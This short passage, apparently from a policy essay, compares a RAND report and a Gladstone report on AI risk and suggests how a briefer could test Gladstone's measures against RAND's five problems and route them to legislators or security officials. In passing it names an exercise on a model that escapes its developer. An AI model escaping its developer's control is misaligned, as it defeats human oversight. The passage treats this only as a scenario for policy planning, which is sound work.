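
The two reports differ in too many ways to serve as a test. One came from a government contract that predated ChatGPT's success, and the other was a short paper for readers who had heard two years of arguments about AI. They are more useful together. A briefer could use RAND's five problems to question each of Gladstone's measures, then sort the measures that hold up by who has the power to carry them out. Licensing would go to a legislator, while an exercise on a model that escapes its developer could go to a security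 official the same week.
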